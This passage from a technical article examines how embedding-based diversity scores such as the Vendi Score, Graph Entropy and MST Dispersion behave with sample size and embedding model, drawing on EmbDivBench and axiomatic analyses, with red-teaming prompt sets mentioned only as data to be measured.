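The ordinary Vendi Score, of order 1, has no such simple correction, but quantum physics provides a good approximation for the extreme case in which embeddings point in random directions and fill all d dimensions evenly. *Average Entropy of a Subsystem* (Page, 1993) calculates the expected entropy of one part of a quantum system whose overall state is random. The eigenvalues in that problem come from a random matrix scaled so that they add up to 1, as do the eigenvalues behind the Vendi Score when embeddings are random. If m is the smaller dimension of the matrix and M the larger, the average entropy is about log m − m/(2M). Page also conjectured an exact formula, which Sen (1996) proved in a letter with the same title. The derivation uses complex numbers and embeddings are real, but this makes little difference for large matrices.

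For texts, m is the smaller of n and d, and M is the larger. Taking the exponential gives

Vendi Score ≈ m × exp(−m/2M)

The table shows the result for three common embedding sizes.

| Texts | 384 dimensions | 768 dimensions | 4,096 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 88 | 94 | 99 |
| 500 | 262 | 361 | 470 |
| 1,000 | 317 | 523 | 885 |
| 5,000 | 370 | 711 | 2,719 |
| 10,000 | 377 | 739 | 3,337 |
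| Unlimited | 384 | 768 | 4,096 |

With 100 texts, all three columns are close to 100, so the score mostly measures sample size. With 10,000 texts, the scores for the two smaller models are near their limits and mostly measure the number of dimensions. A dataset of 500 texts scores 262 in 384 dimensions and 470 in 4,096, although the texts are spread as evenly as possible in both. Raw Vendi Scores from models with different numbers of dimensions therefore cannot be compared.

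The bias arises because the true eigenvalues are all equal here, but chance makes some directions more common in the sample than others, so the sample eigenvalues are unequal. For 768 texts in 768 dimensions, Page's calculation gives eigenvalues from almost zero to four times the average, and a score of 466. For 5,000 texts, the range narrows to between 0.37 and 1.94 times the average, and the score is 711. The entropy deficit is at most about one half, so the score is at least 61% of the smaller of n and d. That can still be far below the true value when n is much smaller than d.

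Embeddings of real texts are spread unevenly. They share a common direction, and their eigenvalues decay from a few large ones to a long tail of tiny ones. The 1,000 lines of news mentioned earlier had a Vendi Score of about 90, far below even the 317 for evenly spread texts in 384 dimensions. The size of the bias then depends on the tail, because a few hundred texts are enough to estimate the large eigenvalues well, but rare topics that together make up a tenth of the source may require many thousands. *The Geometry of Saturation* (Gupta, 2026) gives an expansion for effective rank in which the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n, with a coefficient that depends on the entire spectrum, so no single correction factor could work for every dataset.

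The direction of the bias is more certain than its size. Farnia, Jalali and Ospanov proved in *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* that the expected logarithm of the Vendi Score never falls as the sample grows, whatever the source or kernel. One way to see this is to leave out each text in turn from a sample of 1,000. The average of the 1,000 smaller samples' matrices (in the version that compares dimensions instead of texts) is the full sample's matrix, and the entropy of an average is never lower than the average of the entropies. The result concerns expected values, so a particular dataset can still lose diversity as it grows, for example if someone adds copies of one prompt.

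### How many texts are enough?

Ospanov and Farnia (2025), in *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?*, looked for sample sizes at which the score settles. At order 2, they proved that with probability 1 − δ,

|1/√score − 1/√V| ≤ √(32 × log(2/δ)/n)

The bound holds for every kernel and doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, d. The bound at order 1 does depend on d, and the number of texts needed grows roughly in proportion to it.

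These bounds are much too loose to use for choosing a sample size. With a true value of 200 and 10,000 texts, the order-2 bound guarantees with 95% confidence only that the score is at least 31, while the exact formula gives about 196. For 5,000 texts in 768 dimensions, the order-1 bound allows an error of about 22 in the logarithm of the score, but that logarithm can't be larger than 6.6. The bounds show that the scores converge and how the error scales, but the useful sample sizes come from experiments.

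Ospanov and Farnia computed scores for increasingly large samples of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, using 768-dimensional embeddings. The Vendi Score had almost settled by 5,000 images with the cosine kernel but was still rising substantially at 20,000 with a Gaussian kernel. The order-2 score nearly reached its limit with fewer than 10,000 images under both kernels.

The same contrast between kernels appeared with text. For 400,000 paragraphs about 100 countries, written by GPT-4 and embedded in 3,072 dimensions, the cosine score leveled off quickly as the sample grew, while the Gaussian score kept rising. The paragraphs covered a narrow and fairly regular set of subjects, though, so a mixed collection of prompts might need a larger sample even with the cosine kernel.

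The kernels differ because the cosine kernel can have at most d independent directions, while the Gaussian kernel has no such maximum, so every new text can add another direction. With a small enough bandwidth, the score equals n at every sample size. A Gaussian Vendi Score of order 1 should therefore be reported with its sample size, because it may not be close to any limiting value.

Ospanov and Farnia proposed a truncated Vendi Score as a substitute. It keeps only the t largest eigenvalues, adds an equal share of the remaining total to each, and applies the usual formula. For example, with t = 2, eigenvalues of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 become 0.6 and 0.4, and the score falls from 3.22 to 1.96. A sample size proportional to t is enough to estimate the truncated score under any kernel. In their experiments with t = 10,000, the score levelled off shortly after 10,000 samples.

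The truncated score converges because it is easier to estimate. It can never exceed t, and it discards the tail of the spectrum, where rare prompts are. With cosine similarity, truncation changes nothing if t is at least d, so it matters mainly for Gaussian kernels. Ospanov and Farnia also showed that two common shortcuts for large datasets, random features and the Nyström method (which approximates the similarity matrix from a subset of its rows), converge to the truncated score. A paper that uses either shortcut is therefore in effect reporting a truncated score and needs to state t.

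### Which way each score moves

Other scores are biased in other directions. The table below shows typical scores for random samples from the imaginary source described earlier, which has 200 equally common topics. Texts on the same topic are identical, and texts on different topics are unrelated.

| Score | 100 texts | 1,000 texts | 10,000 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendi Score, order 1 | 73 | 180 | 198 |
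| Vendi Score, order 2 | 67 | 167 | 196 |
| Order 2 without the diagonal | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| Chamfer distance | 0.61 | 0.007 | 0.000 |
| Sum of pairwise distances | 4,925 | 497,003 | 49.7 million |
| Graph Entropy | 459 | 6,902 | 92,052 |

Both Vendi Scores rise towards 200 as the sample grows. Order 2 is further from its limit than order 1 at each sample size, because all the topics are equally common. But order 2 has an exact correction, and for sources with a long tail, its true value is lower than order 1's and so takes fewer texts to reach.

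The Chamfer distance, the average distance to the nearest neighbour, falls as the sample grows, because each text has more chances of a close neighbour. In a sample of 100 texts, 61% have no other text on the same topic, while in a sample of 1,000 almost every text has one. Real texts on the same topic differ, so the distance would fall more gradually and not all the way to zero. A large dataset could therefore look more diverse than a small one by the Vendi Score and less diverse by the Chamfer distance, even if both came from the same source. Adding texts also can't reduce the largest distance in a dataset or increase the smallest.

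Scores that are sums grow with the number of texts, n, as Su and colleagues warn for several of the scores in their survey. Dividing the sum of pairwise distances by the number of pairs gives their mean, which removes this growth. For Graph Entropy, dividing by n is not enough, since each text's entropy also grows with the logarithm of the number of other texts. The log-determinant instead falls as texts are added once n exceeds the embedding dimension, d. If a constant of one millionth is added to each eigenvalue, every text beyond that point adds a zero eigenvalue and lowers the score by about 13.8. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 texts in 384 dimensions would lower the score by roughly 13,500, even with no change in the source.

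Mean pairwise distance has no finite-sample bias, because it averages over pairs of different texts and each pair is a fair draw from the source. If the average also includes each text's zero distance to itself, the expected score is multiplied by 1 − 1/n, which makes it 10% too low for ten texts. Mean pairwise distance is the most common score and tolerates different sample sizes best, but it barely separates one highly varied source from another.

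### Intervals, curves and equal sizes

A confidence interval shows how much a score varies from sample to sample, but it doesn't remove bias. Farnia, Jalali and Ospanov proved in *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* that the Vendi Scores of repeated samples cluster around their expected value for that sample size rather than the true value. A study can therefore report a narrow interval around a number that is much too low.

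The bootstrap, a common way to get an interval, adds further bias. It draws new datasets of size n from the original dataset with replacement, so some texts appear several times and others not at all. At order 2, the bias formula applies a second time, with the dataset in place of the source. For 1,000 texts from a source with a true value of 200, the score is about 167, and the bootstrap scores average about 143. An interval based on the spread of the bootstrap scores could exclude both the observed score and the true one. Fresh samples from the source avoid this problem, as do smaller subsets drawn without replacement.

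A curve of the score against n is more informative than a single score. To draw one, a researcher takes several random subsets at each of a range of sizes and plots their average score. If the curve flattens well before the full dataset, the score is probably close to its limit. If it is still rising, the final score depends on where the collection stopped. Chun and colleagues describe such curves as a common workaround in neuroscience, along with ad hoc extrapolation when the curve hasn't flattened. Extrapolation requires a guess about the part of the spectrum's tail that can't yet be estimated from the sample. The spread between subsets also becomes misleadingly small as they approach the size of the full dataset, because two subsets that each include 95% of it contain almost the same texts.

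The simplest way to compare two datasets of different sizes is to repeatedly draw random subsets of the larger one, each as large as the smaller dataset, and compare their average score with the smaller dataset's score. This throws away information, and if the smaller dataset has only 100 texts, both scores may be too close to 100 to show a difference. But the method needs no correction formula, so it works for every score, including those with no known correction.

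### Do rankings hold at equal sizes?

An experiment by Su and colleagues suggests that diversity scores can rank datasets correctly even when their values are biased. They simulated clustered embeddings and built sequences of five datasets in which one of three properties increased step by step: the number of clusters, the balance between them or the distance between them. They then checked whether each score put the five datasets in the right order. Every dataset had 10,000 points, and they repeated the test in 256, 384, 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 dimensions.

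Six scores met the researchers' standard on all three kinds of change in 384 dimensions. The Vendi Score, its order-2 version, DCScore and Graph Entropy also met it in all the other dimensions tested. Mean pairwise distance fell short in 256 and 1,024 dimensions, and the log-determinant fell short in 2,048. Mean pairwise distance, the only unbiased score of the six, therefore ranked the datasets less reliably than several biased ones.

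But this was a mild test of finite-sample bias, because the datasets had at most 50 tight clusters and 10,000 points are plenty for that many. Farnia, Jalali and Ospanov cite a classical approximation for the entropy of a sample, which puts the bias at about (r − 1)/2n for r equally common categories and n points. With 50 clusters and 10,000 points, the bias is about 0.25% of the score. The researchers also scaled the distances between clusters to keep them comparable across dimensions, and ranked datasets only against others with the same number of dimensions. The experiment therefore supports comparisons within one embedding model, but it doesn't justify comparing a score in 384 dimensions with one in 4,096.

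*Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* compares real photographs with the output of image generators, using a Gaussian kernel and samples of up to 20,000 images. None of the curves of score against sample size had levelled off for the photographs, but the photographs scored higher than the generated images at every sample size. A gap at every size is much better evidence of a difference in diversity than a gap at one size.

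Even when two sources are compared using samples of equal size, their ranking can reverse as the samples grow. Suppose that source A has 100 equally common, unrelated topics. Half of source B's texts are on a single topic, and the other half are spread evenly over 5,000 rare ones. With 1,000 texts from each, A has a Vendi Score of about 95 and B about 43. With 10,000, A scores almost 100 and B about 106. Their true values are 100 and 141. A red-teaming set could easily resemble B, with one very common request and many rare ones, and a comparison based on 1,000 prompts could then rank it below a less diverse set.

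## Do the scores respond when diversity is changed on purpose?

A direct way to test a diversity score is to build several datasets that differ in one respect, such as the number of topics, and see whether the score ranks them correctly. The simulation in the previous section was one such test and is half of a benchmark called EmbDivBench. In the other half, Su and colleagues repeated the test with sentences from Wikipedia, and most scores did much worse.

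### Datasets with a known order

EmbDivBench varies Stirling's three properties one at a time, using a series of five datasets for each. Every dataset has 10,000 items, grouped into topics (such as anthropology) within broader domains (such as the humanities).

| Property | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 topics | 10 domains, topics of equal size |
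| Balance | From topics of equal size to one topic with half the items | 50 topics, 10 domains |
| Disparity | 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 domains | 50 topics of equal size |

In the disparity series, 10 domains means five related topics in each, while 50 domains means that every topic comes from a different one.

In the simulated datasets, each topic is a tight cluster of random points, and groups of clusters represent domains. For the Wikipedia datasets, the researchers chose domains and topics whose names have embeddings far apart, collected sentences of 100 to 300 characters from articles on each topic, and embedded them with MiniLM, a small model that represents each text as 384 numbers. Each series has five versions with different random choices, which makes 75 Wikipedia datasets.

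The researchers compared each score's ranking with the true one using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for the correct order, −1 for the reverse and 0 on average for a random order. With five datasets, swapping one pair of neighbours lowers the correlation to 0.9. To pass, a score had to average at least 0.9 on each of the three properties, which allows about one such swap per series, with a standard deviation of at most 0.1 across the five versions.

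### Simulated data and real sentences

None of the 21 scores passed on the Wikipedia sentences, including the six that had passed in simulation. The best scores in the four families were Graph Entropy (0.88 on average), Cluster Inertia (0.85), the Chamfer distance (0.82) and the order-1 Vendi Score (0.77). Cluster Inertia sorts the texts into a fixed number of clusters, here 200, and adds up the squared distance from each text to its cluster's centre.

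Performance in simulation poorly predicted performance on text. For disparity, the log-determinant's correlation fell from 1.00 in simulation to 0.24 on text, close to random ordering. Mean pairwise distance lost about half of its average correlation. Disparity was the hardest property to capture in both settings.

No score in either half isolated a single property, which would have required a correlation of at least 0.9 with that property and between −0.2 and 0.2 with the other two. So if one red-teaming set scores higher than another, it may have more topics, more evenly filled topics or topics that are further apart, and the score alone can't show which.

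Su and colleagues recommend against using mean pairwise distance at all. For variety, they suggest the Chamfer distance or MST (minimum spanning tree) Dispersion, the total length of the shortest network that links all the texts. They suggest Graph Entropy for balance and MST Dispersion for disparity, partly because Graph Entropy's lead on disparity did not persist with other embedding models. They consider MST Dispersion the best available choice for disparity, but not a reliable one. For general use, they prefer Graph Entropy, followed by the Vendi Score, which takes much less computation.

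Some of these recommendations depend on the benchmark's design. Every dataset has 10,000 items, so a dataset with more topics has fewer sentences on each, and a sentence's nearest neighbour is likely to be further away. This probably explains why the Chamfer distance does well on variety, and the advantage would disappear if a developer added topics by making the dataset larger. The benchmark also tests only whether a metric puts the datasets in the right order. Graph Entropy often does, but its values remain hard to interpret.

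The Wikipedia labels are also noisy. One of the researchers checked 750 sentences and judged that 17.9% did not fit their topic. One sentence labeled as being about prisons, for example, was about where an inventor of metal detectors went to university. The error rate was similar at all five levels of each series, so the errors are unlikely to have reversed an order, but they could have weakened the correlations. The domains are imperfect too, since "History of mathematics" and "Mathematician" belong to different ones. Part of the drop between simulation and text may therefore come from the benchmark rather than the scores.

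EmbDivBench covers only single English sentences, and it changes diversity in large steps, such as from 10 topics to 20. Two candidate safety datasets may differ by much less than that, and they may contain long prompts or whole conversations. Passing EmbDivBench would be good evidence that a score can detect large differences in topic, but the scores haven't passed it yet.

### Three rules for a diversity score

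Another approach is to state rules that any diversity score should obey and look for violations. Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Measuring Diversity*, propose three rules, or axioms, for datasets of a fixed size:

- Monotonicity: if some distances between texts grow and none shrink, the score must rise.
- Uniqueness: if a copy of another text replaces a text that was unlike all the others, the score must fall.
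- Continuity: a tiny change in the distances must not make the score jump.

None of the 14 measures checked satisfies all three properties. Mean pairwise distance and the order-2 Vendi Score fail uniqueness. The order-1 Vendi Score, the determinant and the sum version of the Chamfer distance fail both uniqueness and monotonicity. The share of texts that are unique satisfies uniqueness but fails the other two, because it doesn't depend on how far apart the texts are.

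One of their counterexamples has three prompts, A, B and C, whose arrows lie in a plane, with B between the other two. The angle from A to B is 63 degrees and from B to C is 23 degrees, so A and C are 86 degrees apart. The cosines are 0.454 for A and B, 0.921 for B and C, and 0.071 for A and C, and their squares add up to 1.059. The similarity matrix contains each pair twice, plus three 1s on the diagonal, so the mean squared cosine is (3 + 2 × 1.059)/9 = 0.569 and the order-2 score is 1.76.

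Now replace B with a second copy of C. The cosines become 0.071, 1 and 0.071, the mean squared cosine falls to 0.558, and the score rises to 1.79. The dataset has lost a distinct prompt and gained a duplicate, but its score has gone up. The reason is that B was fairly similar to A, whereas a copy of C is almost unrelated to A, and this outweighs the small increase in similarity to C. Other scores make the same mistake:

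| Score | A, B and C | A and two copies of C |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Chamfer distance | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Vendi Score, order 1 | 1.86 | 1.89 |
| Vendi Score, order 2 | 1.76 | 1.79 |
| Graph Entropy | 1.31 | 0.69 |

Graph Entropy gets this example right but fails others. A dataset with two copies each of two very similar prompts, 0.01 apart, has a Graph Entropy of 2.77. Replacing one of the four with an unrelated prompt, at a distance of 1 from the rest, reduces the score to 1.32. This breaks both monotonicity and uniqueness. The score falls because Graph Entropy measures how even the distances are, and one outlier makes them very uneven.

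The order-1 Vendi Score can also fall when texts move apart. In another example from Mironov and Prokhorenkova, three arrows point at 0, 34 and 115 degrees, and the third then moves about 6 degrees further from the other two. The score falls from 1.941 to 1.916 because the Vendi Score treats opposite directions as the same, and the first and third arrows, already more than 90 degrees apart, are now closer to opposite. The order-2 score, which Mironov and Prokhorenkova list as monotonic, also falls, from 1.89 to 1.84. It is monotonic only if no similarity is negative.

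The Vendi Score can fall as points move apart even when no similarities are negative. *Geometric Kernel Diversity* gives an example with three points and a Gaussian kernel, whose similarities are always positive. Two of the distances between the points stay at 1 while the third grows from 1.76 to 1.99, and the order-1 Vendi Score falls from 2.294 to 2.288.

### How much do the violations matter?

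Counterexamples show that a metric can fail, but not how often. *Geometric Kernel Diversity* measured the failure rate on 5,000 sets of ten photographs, each set showing one kind of object. The researchers replaced each photograph's embedding with a copy of every other embedding in its set, one at a time, for 450,000 replacements in all. Average pairwise distance wrongly rose in 18.9% of cases, the order-2 Vendi Score in 12.7% and the order-1 score in 1.8%. The determinant never rose, because any exact duplicate makes it zero.

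They also increased one distance at a time. When the increases were small, typically about 5%, the order-1 Vendi Score fell in fewer than 0.1% of cases. With the largest possible increases, it fell in about a third of cases, but always by less than 1%. The determinant fell in 21% of cases with the small increases and 88% with the largest. Each set had ten images, so these rates may not hold for thousands of prompts. Still, the results suggest that these drops in the order-1 Vendi Score are mostly harmless, and that mean pairwise distance's problem with duplicates is more serious.

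It is also unclear whether a good score should obey the axioms. Mironov and Prokhorenkova prove that any score with uniqueness and continuity can't depend on which texts are duplicated. Suppose that two datasets are identical except that one has an extra copy of prompt A and the other has an extra copy of prompt B. If the extra copy of A is changed very slightly, it is no longer a duplicate, so by uniqueness the first dataset must now score higher than the second. By continuity, such a small change barely affects the score, so the first dataset can't have scored lower before the change. The same argument with the datasets swapped shows that the second can't have scored lower either, so their scores must be equal.

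Moving one copy at a time in this way shows that a continuous score that obeys uniqueness must be the same for the six prompts used earlier, split 3, 2 and 1 between three topics, as for six prompts split 2, 2 and 2. Such a score can't respond to balance among exact copies, but Stirling counts balance as part of diversity, and EmbDivBench tests whether scores respond to it. The Vendi Score does respond to balance among exact copies, which is partly why it fails uniqueness. For a safety test in which 90 of 100 prompts repeat three requests, measuring balance may be worth that failure.

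Mironov and Prokhorenkova constructed two scores that obey all three axioms, but both are NP-hard, so no known method can compute them exactly in a reasonable time for large datasets. *Geometric Kernel Diversity* proposes a score that obeys the axioms when the distances are straight-line distances, and gives a fast way to approximate it in any number of dimensions. The score places an identical mound on every point and measures the total volume the mounds cover, counting overlaps once. Exact copies add nothing to that volume, so this score too ignores how many copies of each point the dataset contains.

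### Magnitude

*Metric Space Magnitude for Evaluating the Diversity of Latent Representations* (Limbeck, Andreeva and colleagues, 2023) proposes measures based on magnitude, a mathematical notion of the effective size of a set of points. To compute magnitude, one chooses a scale t, converts each distance d into a similarity exp(−t × d), inverts the matrix of similarities and adds up the entries of the inverse. For two texts this gives 2/(1 + exp(−t × d)), which is close to 1 when t is very small, as if they were the same text, and close to 2 when t is large.

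For three unrelated topics at a distance of 1 from each other, the magnitude is 1.73 at a scale of 1 and 2.96 at a scale of 5. MagArea, the version in EmbDivBench, averages the magnitude over a range of scales. This avoids choosing a single bandwidth, which can greatly change a Gaussian Vendi Score, but someone still has to choose where the range ends. Su and colleagues set the end jointly for the five datasets in each series, so a MagArea from one series can be compared with one from another only if both used the same range.

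Exact copies have to be merged before the matrix can be inverted, so magnitude also ignores how many copies each item has. Limbeck and colleagues report that magnitude outperformed existing measures on several tasks, but MagArea did less well in EmbDivBench. It was not among the six scores that passed in simulation, and its average on Wikipedia sentences was no higher than the Vendi Score's 0.77. It also took about 22 of the 25 hours of computing time that the 21 scores needed for the Wikipedia datasets.

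### Tests by a score's own developers

Most evidence about new scores comes from the people who proposed them. A recent example is PLDiv, which Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) designed to detect redundancy. The basic version uses the same shortest network as MST Dispersion, but sums the squared lengths of its links and divides by four. An exact copy of an item adds a link of length zero, so it doesn't change the score.

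Their main redundancy test used 400 instructions from Dolly-15K, an open dataset from Databricks. They replaced 10%, 25%, 50% or 75% of the instructions with close neighbours of the ones that remained, keeping the total fixed and the mix of task types roughly the same. PLDiv fell steadily, from 115.5 with no replacements to 92.7 with 75% replaced. It had the highest correlation with the share of original instructions, ahead of the Vendi Score, DCScore, MagArea and three word-overlap measures.

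The replacements had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5 to the instructions they were chosen to resemble, compared with about 0.1 for random pairs of the same task type. Golchin and Wetter's cut-off for near-duplicates was 0.95, so the replacements were not near-duplicates in the usual sense. The test therefore shows that PLDiv falls when a dataset concentrates on related instructions, but it doesn't show how well PLDiv detects rewordings.

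In a second test, on machine-written story endings grouped in sets of ten, PLDiv matched human ratings of diversity less well than some other scores. Ba and colleagues found that 118 of the 203 sets contained exact duplicates. When they kept only the other 85 sets, PLDiv had the highest correlation with the ratings under all five embedding models. Its correlations ranged from 0.55 to 0.63, compared with 0.54 to 0.59 for the Vendi Score. They decided on this analysis after seeing the first results, and the margins are small for 85 sets. Excluding sets with duplicates also removes the redundancy that many users want to detect.

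PLDiv also fails on the example with prompts A, B and C. Replacing B with a copy of C nearly triples the score, from 0.076 to 0.216, because squaring gives so much weight to the one long link that remains. Ba and colleagues prove that PLDiv is monotonic, but only in the sense that it rises when every distance grows by the same factor. This is much weaker than Mironov and Prokhorenkova's axiom, which the basic version of PLDiv also fails because lengthening a distance outside the network doesn't change the score.

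Developers' tests can favour their own score even when the developers are honest, because they decide what counts as more diverse. *Measuring Dataset Diversity from a Geometric Perspective* (Ba, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper on PLDiv, drew eight pairs of point clouds and labelled the cloud with the richer geometric structure in each pair as more diverse. PLDiv matched the labels on all eight pairs, the Vendi Score and MagArea on seven, and DCScore on only three. But DCScore passed EmbDivBench's simulation, where "more diverse" meant more clusters, more even clusters or clusters further apart.

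The settings also matter. In another simulation, Ba and colleagues increased the number of directions in which the data varied. PLDiv's correlation with this number was 0.99 and the Vendi Score's was 0.65. But the total spread of the data also grew, and the Vendi Score used a Gaussian kernel, which depends on spread. When they held the total spread constant, the Vendi Score's correlation rose to 0.998, slightly above PLDiv's 0.984. They deserve credit for reporting both versions, because the first alone would have made the Vendi Score look far worse than it is.

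Developers' own results are good evidence that a score can respond to diversity, but weaker evidence that it is better than other scores. Su and colleagues' comparison is better evidence for ranking scores because they proposed none of the 21 they tested. They did not test PLDiv, but their good results for MST Dispersion give some indirect support to scores based on the shortest network, although not to squaring the lengths.

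### Why temperature is a weak stand-in for diversity

Ba and colleagues also tested how well each score predicts sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random a language model's output is. The study that introduced DCScore used temperature in a similar way. Temperature is not the same as diversity, but it is a convenient target because a researcher can generate as many sets of responses as needed and knows the temperature of each.

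A language model writes by giving every possible next word (or part of a word) a probability and picking one at random according to those probabilities. To apply a temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. For example, a temperature of 2 changes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.75 and 0.25, while a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 0.99 and 0.01.

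Temperature adjusts word probabilities by the same formula whether the candidate words are "big" and "large" or "yes" and "no". Raising it therefore increases variation in wording as well as in meaning. A score that correctly ignored rewordings could track temperature less closely than one that counted them as new ideas.

Higher temperatures also reduce quality. Suppose one sensible word has a probability of 99% and 10,000 nonsensical ones share the remaining 1% equally. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.2 increases the chance of picking nonsense from 1% to about 9%, and at 1.5 it is about 50%. A real model's probabilities are less extreme, but the same thing happens to some degree. Garbled responses may be far apart in embedding space, so a diversity score could rise with temperature because the text is getting worse.

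Changing the temperature does not control the properties that EmbDivBench varies. At a higher temperature, a model may still give the same kind of answer to one question in different words, while another question may produce several distinct answers even at a low temperature. A correlation with temperature shows that a score responds to randomness in the text. To show that it responds to diversity of content, a researcher would have to keep the temperature fixed and change the topics or requests.

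## How much does the result depend on the embedding model?

In EmbDivBench, many diversity scores ranked randomly generated points well but did badly on Wikipedia sentences, whose positions came from an embedding model. Su and colleagues list the geometry of embeddings as one possible reason for the drop. Changing the embedding model can change a dataset's score several-fold and can change which of two datasets scores higher.

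### A direction that all texts share

Many embedding models give even unrelated texts a clearly positive cosine, because all their embeddings share a common direction. Researchers call this anisotropy.

Suppose a dataset has ten equally common, unrelated topics, and the texts on each topic are identical. If the embeddings of different topics are at right angles, the spectrum has ten eigenvalues of 0.1, and the Vendi Score is 10. Now suppose all the embeddings also share a component large enough to give unrelated topics a cosine of 0.6. The texts are the same, but the spectrum has one eigenvalue of 0.64, for the shared component, and nine of 0.04. The Vendi Score falls to 4.2 and the order-2 score to 2.4. Mean pairwise distance falls from 0.90 to 0.36.

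The scores also can't be read as the number of topics. With the same common component, 20 topics would have a Vendi Score of 5.9 and 100 topics would have 12.1, so five times as many topics would only about double the score. The order-2 score can't exceed 2.8, however many topics there are.

Anisotropy also makes the order-2 score behave more like mean pairwise distance. Two texts whose cosine would be s without the common component have a cosine of 0.6 + 0.4s with it. The square of that cosine is 0.36 + 0.48s + 0.16s², so the term in s, which depends only on average similarity, has three times the weight of the term in s². In Friedman and Dieng's example with coloured shapes, the set with four different items had the same average similarity as the set with two pairs of copies. The common component shrinks the difference between their order-2 scores from a third (2.67 and 2) to 3% (1.52 and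 1.47). A fairly small difference in average similarity could then reverse the ranking.

*Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings* (Ren, Sun and Liang, 2025) measured the common component of 38 embedding models by averaging each model's embeddings of 100,000 English Wikipedia sentences. When embeddings have length 1, the squared length of their mean is the average cosine between texts. The table shows this average cosine for four of the models, and the scores the ten topics would get if unrelated topics had that cosine.

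| Model | Length of mean | Average cosine | Mean pairwise distance | Vendi Score | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No common component | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 10 | 10 |
| MiniLM-L6 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.87 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| BGE-base v1.5 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.59 | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| Snowflake-m | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| E5-large-instruct | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 3.0 | 1.8 |

The last three columns are calculated for an idealized dataset, but the means are measured, and they can severely limit the score of a real dataset. An average of squares is never less than the square of the average, so with E5-large-instruct, the order-2 score of those 100,000 Wikipedia sentences can't exceed 1/0.85⁴, or about 1.9. A reader who took the score as an effective number of distinct texts would conclude that the sample contained fewer than two.

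Twenty of the 38 models had a mean of length 0.75 or more. The proportion among all models is probably lower, because Ren and colleagues deliberately added models with large means after seeing early results. MiniLM-L6, which EmbDivBench used for its main results on text, had the smallest mean, so a common direction probably explains little of the drop between simulated points and sentences.

### Subtracting the mean

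One remedy is to centre the embeddings and rescale them to length 1. For the ten topics, this removes the eigenvalue of 0.64 and leaves nine equal eigenvalues, so the Vendi Score is 9. The score is one too low because ten equally spaced points span only nine directions around their centre.

But subtracting a dataset's own mean also removes whatever its texts have in common. Suppose another dataset has ten rewordings of a single request, with a cosine of 0.95 between every pair. Its Vendi Score is 1.3, which is reasonable. After centring, it also has nine equal eigenvalues and scores 9, the same as ten unrelated topics. Using mean pairwise distance instead doesn't help, because after centring it is about 1 for any number of equally common, unrelated topics.

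It is safer to subtract the model's mean embedding over a large, varied collection of other texts, as Ren and colleagues did with Wikipedia. This removes what the model adds to every embedding but keeps what the texts in one dataset share. The table compares the two methods, assuming that the model gives unrelated texts a cosine of 0.6.

| Vendi Score | Ten unrelated topics | Ten rewordings of one request |
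|---|---|---|
| No centring | 4.2 | 1.3 |
| Subtracting the dataset's own mean | 9 | 9 |
| Subtracting the model's mean on other texts | 10 | 1.8 |

Anyone comparing two datasets should therefore subtract the same mean vector from both. The choice of texts for computing that mean is less clear. Safety prompts are mostly questions and instructions, while Wikipedia sentences are mostly statements, so subtracting a Wikipedia mean could leave behind a component that all the prompts share.

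Ren and colleagues' results suggest that the common direction carries little useful information, although they did not compute diversity scores. They removed it from the embeddings of all 38 models and reran a large set of standard tests. Classification improved clearly in 29 models and got clearly worse in none, but the gains were small. In a separate comparison of five models, the average score across all tasks rose by 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points for the two with the largest means and hardly changed for MiniLM-L6. Removing a random direction instead had almost no effect.

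More aggressive corrections made performance worse. Whitening, which centres the data and then rescales every direction to have the same variance, lowered the average score of all five models by between 0.6 and 5.2 points. This suggests that some of the unevenness in embeddings reflects real structure in the texts. Whitening is a bigger problem for a diversity score, because it removes the unevenness in the spectrum that the score measures. Whitening a large dataset using its own statistics would make its eigenvalues all about equal, so its Vendi Score would be close to the number of dimensions whatever the texts were about.

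### The same texts under another model

A direction shared by a model's embeddings mostly compresses the scores. Models also differ in which texts they place close together, and no correction to the mean can remove those differences.

Su and colleagues re-embedded EmbDivBench's Wikipedia sentences with two much larger models, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and E5-mistral-7B. Under all three models, no score was perfect, disparity was the hardest property to capture, and the four families of scores ranked in the same order on average.

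Individual scores varied more across embedding models. With MiniLM, mean pairwise distance tracked neither balance nor variety well. With Qwen3 it tracked both fairly well, and with E5 it tracked balance well but variety poorly. Graph Entropy's correlation with the true order of disparity was 0.80 with MiniLM and 0.50 with Qwen3. Its average over the three models was 0.61, compared with 0.70 for MST Dispersion, which is why Su and colleagues prefer MST Dispersion for measuring disparity.

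They leave the reasons for these differences to future work. For mean pairwise distance, one likely reason is that it changes little at high diversity, rising only from 0.90 to 0.98 when the number of unrelated topics goes from 10 to 50. Models differ in which topics they place close together, and if a model places some of the added topics close to the existing ones, this can easily cancel the increase.

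Most scores did better with Qwen3, perhaps partly because Su and colleagues used the same model to build the benchmark. They chose domains and topics whose names had Qwen3 embeddings far apart, so the categories were likely to be well separated under that model. They base their main conclusions on MiniLM because, they note, Qwen3 and E5 were optimized for retrieval and ranking rather than for distances that reflect similarity of meaning.

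The choice of embedding model can also affect how diversity scores compare with each other. Ba and colleagues added classes of handwritten digits to a dataset one at a time and checked whether each score rose with the number of classes. DCScore did about as well as the better scores with one image model but fluctuated more with another.

An embedding model's purpose can matter even more than its quality, as in the earlier comparison of human and AI essays. In their paper on emb-diversity, Su and colleagues matched 826 essays by people with 826 by language models on the same questions. The table shows the scores under one embedding model built to capture meaning and another built to capture writing style.

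| Score | Meaning: human | Meaning: AI | Style: human | Style: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
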